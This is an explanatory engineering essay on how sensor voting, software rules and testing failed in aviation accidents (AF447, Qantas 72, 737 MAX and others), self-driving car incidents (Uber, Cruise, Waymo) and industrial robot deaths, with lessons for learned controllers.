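At Mach 0.8, the ratio of total to static pressure (Pt/Ps) is about 1.52. If ice crystals clog the pitot tube and the ratio drops to 1.06, the formula gives Mach 0.3. In an example from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 to 97 knots and the indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet. The computer also calculates wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, so it mistakes a 30-knot headwind for a 249-knot tailwind.

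The A330's flight control computers normally used the median of the three airspeeds. If one differed too much from the others, the computers discarded it and averaged the remaining two, and if those two also disagreed, they rejected both. A separate check looked for a drop of more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner cannot slow down that fast, so this check can detect a fault even when probes ice up together and their readings still match.

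Shortly after 2:10 a.m. UTC, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic stall protection. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Up to this point, the computers had worked as intended, detecting that the speed readings were unreliable and leaving the flying to the pilots.

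The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61, but the pilots never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It relied on the angle-of-attack vanes. To prevent false alarms, the software ignored the vanes when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because such a weak airflow might not position them properly. But flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots while it was still at about 35,000 feet, and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning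 started again. According to the BEA, he appears to have responded at least twice by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

The probes had passed tests stricter than the regulations required. The official icing standard covered supercooled water droplets, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Airbus added 16 tests to its ten for this standard, including some with ice crystals, which it assumed were 1 mm in diameter. But scientists knew little about the crystals above 30,000 feet, and no wind tunnel could reproduce everything an aircraft might meet there. When BEA examined reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise, it found that most of the events had occurred outside the conditions the standard covered.

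Airbus knew that the probes could ice up. Between February 2005 and March 2009, operators told it of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes, so the failures were probably not independent. Airbus had rated a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major", a category below the most serious ones, because it assumed crews would be trained in the procedure for it. It kept that rating because none of the 16 crews lost control and it concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed.

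Crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but these outcomes looked reassuring and concealed the problem. Air France's simulator exercise covered only low altitudes, and its pilots reported little or no surprise during it. Neither copilot on flight 447 had practised the procedure at high altitude. The airline had just begun replacing the probes with a newer model and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

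French courts have disagreed about who was to blame. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them solely culpable, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). BEA does not assign blame. Its list of causes is more useful to an engineer than either verdict because it includes both the pilots' inputs and the training and cockpit design that help explain them.

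### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen sensors agree

The computers on flight 447 detected that something was wrong. Six months earlier, an Airbus A320 had crashed near Perpignan, in southern France, after two of its sensors failed in a way that looked normal to the computers.

XL Airways Germany flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, was meant to check the systems of a leased aircraft that the airline was returning to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. FlightGlobal reports that water entered at least two of the three sensors and later froze at cruising altitude. According to BEA, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet.

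This matches the third row of the table above. A frozen vane keeps reporting a normal angle of attack for cruise. Because the two frozen sensors agreed and their readings were plausible, the software accepted them and rejected the third sensor, which still worked.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to show that its automatic protection would keep it from stalling. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper on the investigation, describes this as demonstrating the protection "rather than checking" it. A crew checking a system allows for its failure and sets a height and speed at which to abandon the test. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* recounts that this crew instead kept slowing down when the protection did not activate at the expected speed. They were also flying low, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that they lacked training and experience in such flights. The aircraft stalled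 and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people aboard.

The vote relied on a wrong sensor disagreeing with the others. That is reasonable for a broken part, but one careless rinse had affected at least two sensors at once. Checking whether each vane moved as the aircraft slowed might have caught the fault, since a working vane would have shown a steadily rising angle.

### Qantas 72: a spike that passed the filter

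On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three units that process air and motion data began sending brief false values, or spikes. The other two units worked throughout. The faulty unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, as if an altitude were marked as an angle. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains what followed.

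For angle of attack, the flight control computers compared all three values but normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 rather than the median. If either of these two sensors suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, which was long enough for an ordinary spike to pass. They could not filter out a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, because it arrived just as they stopped using the stored value. If one sensor reads 50° and the other 2°, their average is 26°, which would mean a severe stall.

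Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Less than three minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft down again, less sharply. The pilots diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

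Airbus engineers used peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests when they developed the software in 1991 and 1992, but none of these revealed the flaw. They had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit might do. The combination was also extremely rare. The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the spike fault in 128 million hours of unit operation. Only one had pitched an aircraft down, in 28 million flight hours, which is far longer than any flight-test programme.

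Yet testers could have found the flaw on the ground in an afternoon by feeding the software two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. More hours of ordinary flying would have been a very poor way to look for it.

The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and found its rate acceptable for that class, though the true rate is hard to estimate from a single event. According to the ATSB, Airbus redesigned the software anyway, so that false data from any one unit can no longer affect it. Investigators did not find what triggered the spikes. They judged most explanations unlikely but could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

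### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and no vote

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

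Mechanics replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. The next morning, 29 October, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

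On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to about 75° soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, while the right sensor read about 15°. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, but American and French investigators thought a bird strike was more likely. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people aboard died.

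Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed they would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, up to a limit of 2.5° per activation, so the delay makes a large difference:

| Time before the pilot responds | Movement of the stabiliser |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.1° |
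| 10 seconds | 2.5° (the limit) |

The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and had called the result catastrophic. Even after a prompt correction, if the sensor still read too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch and could move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5°.

Boeing tested how pilots coped with an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but the NTSB found in 2019 that the simulations had left out the false sensor reading that would cause one. In a real failure, the same reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and produced alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to deal with several problems at once, unlike Boeing's test pilots, and Boeing had left the system that moved the stabiliser out of the flight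 manual. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong, although the assumptions followed industry guidelines.

An early version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser only 0.6°. Later in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5°. A single false reading could then activate a much stronger system.

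The repaired MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. It also acts only once each time the angle rises too high. The software still cannot determine which of two disagreeing sensors is right, but shutting off is enough because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. A third sensor would be more important for a system that has to keep working.

### JetBlue 1230: a fault in the computer itself

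On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement lasted about four to five seconds, probably while one flight control computer was taking over from another, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four crew suffered minor injuries (AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*).

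In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the evidence points to a computer rather than a sensor. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that technicians traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. Airbus's preliminary analysis found that intense solar radiation may have caused the malfunction, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. A charged particle can change a stored 0 into a 1, so even a correctly written program can calculate with a wrong number. The ATSB warned of this risk to airborne equipment in 2011, after it could not explain the spikes on Qantas 72.

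The backup computer seems to have worked as intended, but people not wearing seat belts can be hurt in the seconds before a backup takes full effect. Three good sensors would not have prevented the upset either, because the error arose after the sensors took their measurements.

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told operators to replace ELAC version L104 with the older L103+ (AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*). Regulators in Europe and the United States made the change compulsory. It potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, and within days FLYING reported that fewer than 100 still needed it. For most aircraft, the remedy was to undo an update, which implies that the tests of L104 had missed a weakness that L103+ did not have. The role of solar radiation is less certain because Airbus's finding was preliminary.

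Airbus acted far more decisively in 2025 than it had on the speed probes. In December 2008 it presented 17 cases of temporary Pitot blocking to the European regulator, which continued to recommend the newer probes without requiring them. In 2025 a single incident with minor injuries led to a compulsory change across the fleet. This was partly because reloading software is much quicker than manufacturing and fitting probes. But Airbus also treated the 2025 incident as a warning of what the fault might do next time, whereas it had taken the safe outcomes of the Pitot incidents as evidence that crews could manage.

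### What carries over to learned controllers

Neural networks can also fail together from a common cause. Suppose a car has three networks that look for obstacles, two of them trained on the same images. If those images include no lorry lying on its side, both networks may report an empty road and outvote the third, as the frozen sensors did near Perpignan. Developers therefore have to measure how often the networks fail on the same scene.

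Boeing's testing of MCAS is also a warning for anyone testing a learned controller. A simulation that deletes a lorry from the car's list of detected objects can show how the planner reacts, but it leaves out everything else that fog would do at the same moment, such as hiding the lane markings, triggering alerts and obscuring the driver's view. Even if drivers have rescued a Level 2 car from its mistakes many times, their record is weak evidence that they will do so next time, as the crews before flight 447 showed.

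Simple plausibility checks for aircraft sensors only partly apply to neural networks that use cameras. An engineer can write a rule that an airliner does not lose 30 knots in a second, but there is no comparable rule for which pixels a camera may produce. In fog, the camera may work perfectly while the network misinterprets the image, so comparing it with a second camera may not reveal the error. Checks on the network's output are more promising. For example, conventional code can detect when a lorry that was 40 m ahead a moment ago disappears from the output.

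Of the lessons from aviation, those about repair apply least to neural networks. Once investigators had found the 1.2-second gap, Airbus could rewrite that part of the algorithm and show why the same accident would not happen again. A neural network that misses an overturned lorry has no equivalent line of code to correct, and retraining it can introduce new errors elsewhere. Conventional software can also get worse between versions, as the ELAC update shows, but Airbus's engineers can at least compare L104 with L103+ line by line.

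## What do self-driving cars do in situations their designers did not plan for?

In a situation its designers did not plan for, a self-driving car still assigns whatever its sensors detect to one of its existing categories and applies the rule for that category, even if neither fits. In 2018 an Uber test car kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle until it was too late to avoid her. In 2023 a Cruise taxi classed a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and dragged her while pulling over. In 2025 Waymo's taxis stopped for school buses and then drove past them, because the software calculated that they were in the way.

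All three companies' cars had learned components, unlike the aircraft that crashed because of false sensor readings. But much of what went wrong was in the rules around those components.

### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

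The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car could have stopped in just over 40 m, even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
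|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
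| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision imminent |

The changing labels did so much damage because of how the software predicted movement. Whenever it gave an object a new label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Working out a speed from positions takes at least two of them:

speed = (new position − old position) / time between them

Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, and with only one position it could not tell that she was moving sideways. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would cover nearly 4 m, about the width of a lane, in 2.8 seconds.

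The software also gave most objects a goal based on their category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, but it gave no goal to "other" objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their measured speed and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

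Uber's software had no category for a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained operators to expect it. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known unsafe situation, and Uber relied on the operator to handle it.

When avoiding a collision required hard braking, another rule made the software wait one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the software calculated after that second that maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash, it would only slow the car gently and sound an alert. Engineers had not programmed it to brake hard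 to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking as hard as the software allowed from that moment would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped little. More time was lost in the 4.4 seconds when the software had detected something but had not predicted that it would cross.

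### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi steered slightly right and braked hard but still hit her. After stopping, it drove on to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

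Cruise had programmed its taxis to either stay where they were after a collision or pull over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the taxi had hit, where on its body the impact had occurred, and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over is often sensible after a scrape with another car, since a taxi stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. Pulling over is also close to SAE International's example of reaching a safe state.

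In this collision, the software wrongly registered a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull over, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to investigate, found two other errors. The taxi had failed to detect where the woman was, and it had misjudged its own position. Because of a map error, it did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane and had little to gain by pulling over. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor and the misjudged impact as the main cause.

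One of the taxi's cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no problem with the sensors.

The software seems to have had no workable category for a person lying against or under the car. But the taxi had correctly identified and tracked the woman as a pedestrian before the impact, so a simple rule could have covered that gap. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate that person should stay still until someone has checked. Following this rule does not require the car to recognise a pair of legs in a wide-angle image.

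After searching its driving records and running simulations for about three weeks, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, an event with Cruise's estimated frequency would happen once every 5 to 50 weeks.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that a car running the updated version would have stayed still in the San Francisco collision. NHTSA closed the federal investigation in January 2025 (*Automated Driving System*, 2025), after Cruise had gone out of business, so there is little evidence from public roads about how well the repair worked.

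Outsiders also found it hard to learn what had happened. A law firm's investigation, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed regulators that day and relied on a video to show it. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

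### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. On most roads, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the bus has finished. Waymo's taxis could do this, but they also had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses.

The two behaviours had caused no known conflict until Waymo changed its method for predicting what other road users would do. The new version, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a taxi that had stopped for a bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The software lacked a rule that staying stopped should take priority over clearing the way.

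This was a regression. It probably involved a learned component, since Waymo's taxis use a learned model for prediction. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, as it did in its flood recall.

Waymo dates its first known case to 22 September 2025. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

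Waymo's engineers noticed that their taxis were passing school buses more often, and identified the fault in October. The company installed new software on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six cases. Austin's count may be higher partly because cases there are more likely to be detected. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras,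 while the Atlanta reports depend on someone happening to see a taxi.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused. The district reported that five of the incidents had happened in November, after a software update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those taxis may not yet have had it.

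That explanation cannot account for the incident of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair was complete. An empty taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, another Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route.

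The November repair corrected how the software weighed staying stopped against clearing the way, but it did not protect against a human wrongly answering whether the bus was loading. In January, the system lacked a check on that answer, such as a second opinion when the taxi's own cameras detect flashing lights.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not disclosed the total and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

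NHTSA's finding shows that the taxis kept passing buses after the repair, but it does not rule out that the repair helped. The faulty software was widely used for only about two months before the repair, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the repair and 21 after it. Most would have happened after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. Even a monthly rate could mislead, because the size of the fleet and the number of people watching for violations also changed.

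The more useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without those numbers, the dispute over how the taxis compare with human drivers is hard to settle. Koopman roughly estimates that the taxis broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo believes its November update made them better than humans in these situations.

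The NTSB's investigation could explain more of the causes, but by early December 2026 the agency appeared to have published only preliminary findings. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Santa Monica: a child the car did detect

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue and ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. The empty taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi's perception seems to have worked. Waymo says the taxi detected her immediately and braked hard, slowing to under 6 mph before it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

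If Waymo's figures are right, the braking removed nearly 90% of the taxi's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. Unlike Cruise's taxi, it then stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the separate question of whether the taxi should have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. It was school drop-off time, and there were other children, double-parked cars and a crossing guard nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before it.

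A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. If a car brakes at a constant rate b over a distance d, its final speed v follows from its initial speed u:

v² = u² − 2bd

The taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached the girl. A taxi travelling at 15 mph and braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 15² = 225 is less than 17² − 6² = 253. This is only a rough guide, because a slower taxi would also have arrived later, when the girl would have been somewhere else.

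The taxi may have lacked a rule that makes it slow down where a child could emerge from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo may also have such a rule and have judged 17 mph to be slow enough. NHTSA is also examining how the taxi is meant to behave around schools and what it did after the impact. The collision is good evidence that the taxi could react quickly, but whether it was cautious enough is much less clear until the investigators publish their findings.

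### Waymo's overall record

Waymo answers criticism of its school bus record partly by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its taxis have "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Whether the mileage supports such comparisons is a separate statistical question, but even a correct figure is little evidence of how the taxis behave around school buses.

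Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a stopped school bus, and human drivers are equally likely to injure a pedestrian on every trip. A self-driving taxi that was 10 times as dangerous as a human on the bus trips, and 12 times as safe on all the others, would still be almost 11 times as safe overall. A rare situation barely changes an average over all trips, just as a few foggy images barely change the average error in training. The record also covers miles driven with older software. Koopman argues that if the bus violations were new in 2025, the earlier miles could not have predicted them. Waymo's own recall report implies that they were new.

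The overall record is more relevant to whether Waymo should have paused near schools. If its taxis are safer around pedestrians, replacing them with human drivers could put children at greater risk. People pass school buses too, as five other vehicles did in January. But Austin had asked for a pause only at certain times of day. Koopman suggests other measures, such as putting safety drivers in the taxis or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from buses. Waymo has accepted temporary limits elsewhere. It kept taxis off some roads after the San Antonio flood, and NHTSA records that it restricted freeway driving after finding that its taxis might enter closed construction zones at speed. A short pause in Austin until the company had shown that its repair worked would have been consistent with both decisions.

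### What it takes to show that a repair works

A developer can fix the software for the exact situation that caused an accident and still leave similar situations dangerous. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and brake without the previous delay. It then replayed the crash in simulation. The new software recognised the woman at about 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes worked for that crossing, but the replay tested only one pedestrian walking at one speed.

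Volvo ran a more informative simulation of its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched that system off because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo varied the woman's walking speed and angle across 20 versions of the crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. A single replay would most likely have shown no collision. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line, so it did not test the recognition problem that Uber's software had failed to solve.

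Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. A useful set of tests for Waymo's repair would vary at least the following.

| What to vary | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the bus stop | Preparing to load, loading, finishing, stop sign out with nobody in sight | 4 |
| Taxi's approach | From behind, from the front, from a side street | 3 |
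| Other traffic | Everyone stops, others drive past, an ambulance arrives | 3 |
| Length of the stop | Ten seconds, two minutes | 2 |
| Remote assistant | Not asked, right answer, wrong answer | 3 |

These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 combinations, without counting changes in light, weather or bus design. One run of each would not be enough, because small differences in position or timing can change a learned model's output. A taxi that wrongly drove on in one encounter out of 100 would still have about a 60% chance of passing 50 tests in a row.

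The length of each test matters too. The Waymo fault appeared after a taxi had begun to yield, so a test that ended as soon as the taxi stopped would have missed it. Waymo has not published the tests it ran before the August release, so it is unclear whether they ended too early.

Developers also have to check that a fix has not caused the opposite problem. A taxi that is too reluctant to move could block an ambulance, and a Cruise car that never pulled over could cause a second crash. Uber shortened its braking delay in stages and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the fatal crash, so its result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of that crash.

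After release, the developer needs to count violations per bus encounter for each software version and sort them by cause. NHTSA's inquiry will need the same breakdown. If the original fault caused the later incidents, the November repair failed. If wrong answers from remote assistants caused most of them, the repair may have worked as Waymo designed it, and the recall was too narrow.

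## How do industrial robots and driverless machines fail?

Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements behind a fence, so they encounter far fewer unexpected situations than a self-driving taxi. Many of the people they kill are inside the fence to clear a jam or clean a sensor. Driverless mining trucks drive in the rain and around human workers, and have slid into each other or started moving while people were climbing aboard. Most of these machines seem to have run conventional software, and there is much less evidence about learned controllers in industry.

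### What the injury data show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. In 34 of them, the robot was fixed in place. The census descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases (59%). Where they specify the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

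That share is a minimum, because some descriptions were too short to include what the worker was doing. It rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

Maintenance takes up a small part of a robot's working life. If it accounts for 5% of the hours people spend working with robots and 59% of the deaths, an hour of maintenance is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. The 5% is a guess, but any plausible figure gives a large ratio. Maintenance workers have to go inside the fences that protect other people from the robots.

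The newest official figures cover injuries of all kinds. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 87% involving fixed robots and 6% mobile ones. They do not report how many happened during maintenance. For 55% of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot had a cage. In 19%, the robot had no power, so "robot-related" injuries can include back strains from lifting a part.

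Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, a category that includes applications such as welding and material handling. Many of these claims may not involve robots designed to work beside people, because claims were more common in the early 2000s, before such robots were widespread. Claims fell by about half over the 20 years, but without reliable numbers of workers, nobody can calculate whether the risk per worker fell too.

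The number of deaths is uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne, also at NIOSH, found over a longer period. US injury records had no separate code for robots, so the total depends on which search terms researchers use and what they count as a robot.

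Neither Layne nor the Ohio team recorded whether a robot had a learned component. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which suggests that learned components played a part in few of them, if any. But injury records would rarely reveal a learned component. An Ohio claim, for example, describes the injury in one to three sentences, and the same injury can occur whether a neural network or hand-written code moved the arm. US statisticians have considered adding a code for robots, which would improve the count, but only an investigator with access to the software could find out how the controller worked.

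### The packing plant in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man in his 40s and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) initially reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking, which sounds like a perception error by a neural network.

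The police rejected this account a day later. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), they said the robot used no AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. It used sensors to find boxes, and security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the arm. If so, the robot detected the box correctly and worked as designed.

The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. The worker was employed by a company that installs robots and had come to check this one. Human error does not explain why the arm could move with such force while he was within its reach. The usual protection during repairs is to cut the power and lock the switch, but a technician cannot test how a robot responds to a sensor while the power is off.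 Many robots therefore have a manual mode, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds down a switch. The news reports do not mention whether this robot had one.

Companies also remove existing safeguards. At a garden supplies firm in West Yorkshire, somebody disabled or bypassed the safety fencing and automatic power cut-off on a bagging line within weeks of its installation in early 2015. The line's robotic arm killed a worker in April 2017 as he tried to clean a sensor, according to the Crown Prosecution Service statement *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*.

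### Driverless trucks in the rain

Mining companies had about 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, two-thirds of them in Australia. A central system assigns each truck a lane and a task, and the truck brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle. Published accounts of the trucks' accidents do not attribute any to a machine-learned component.

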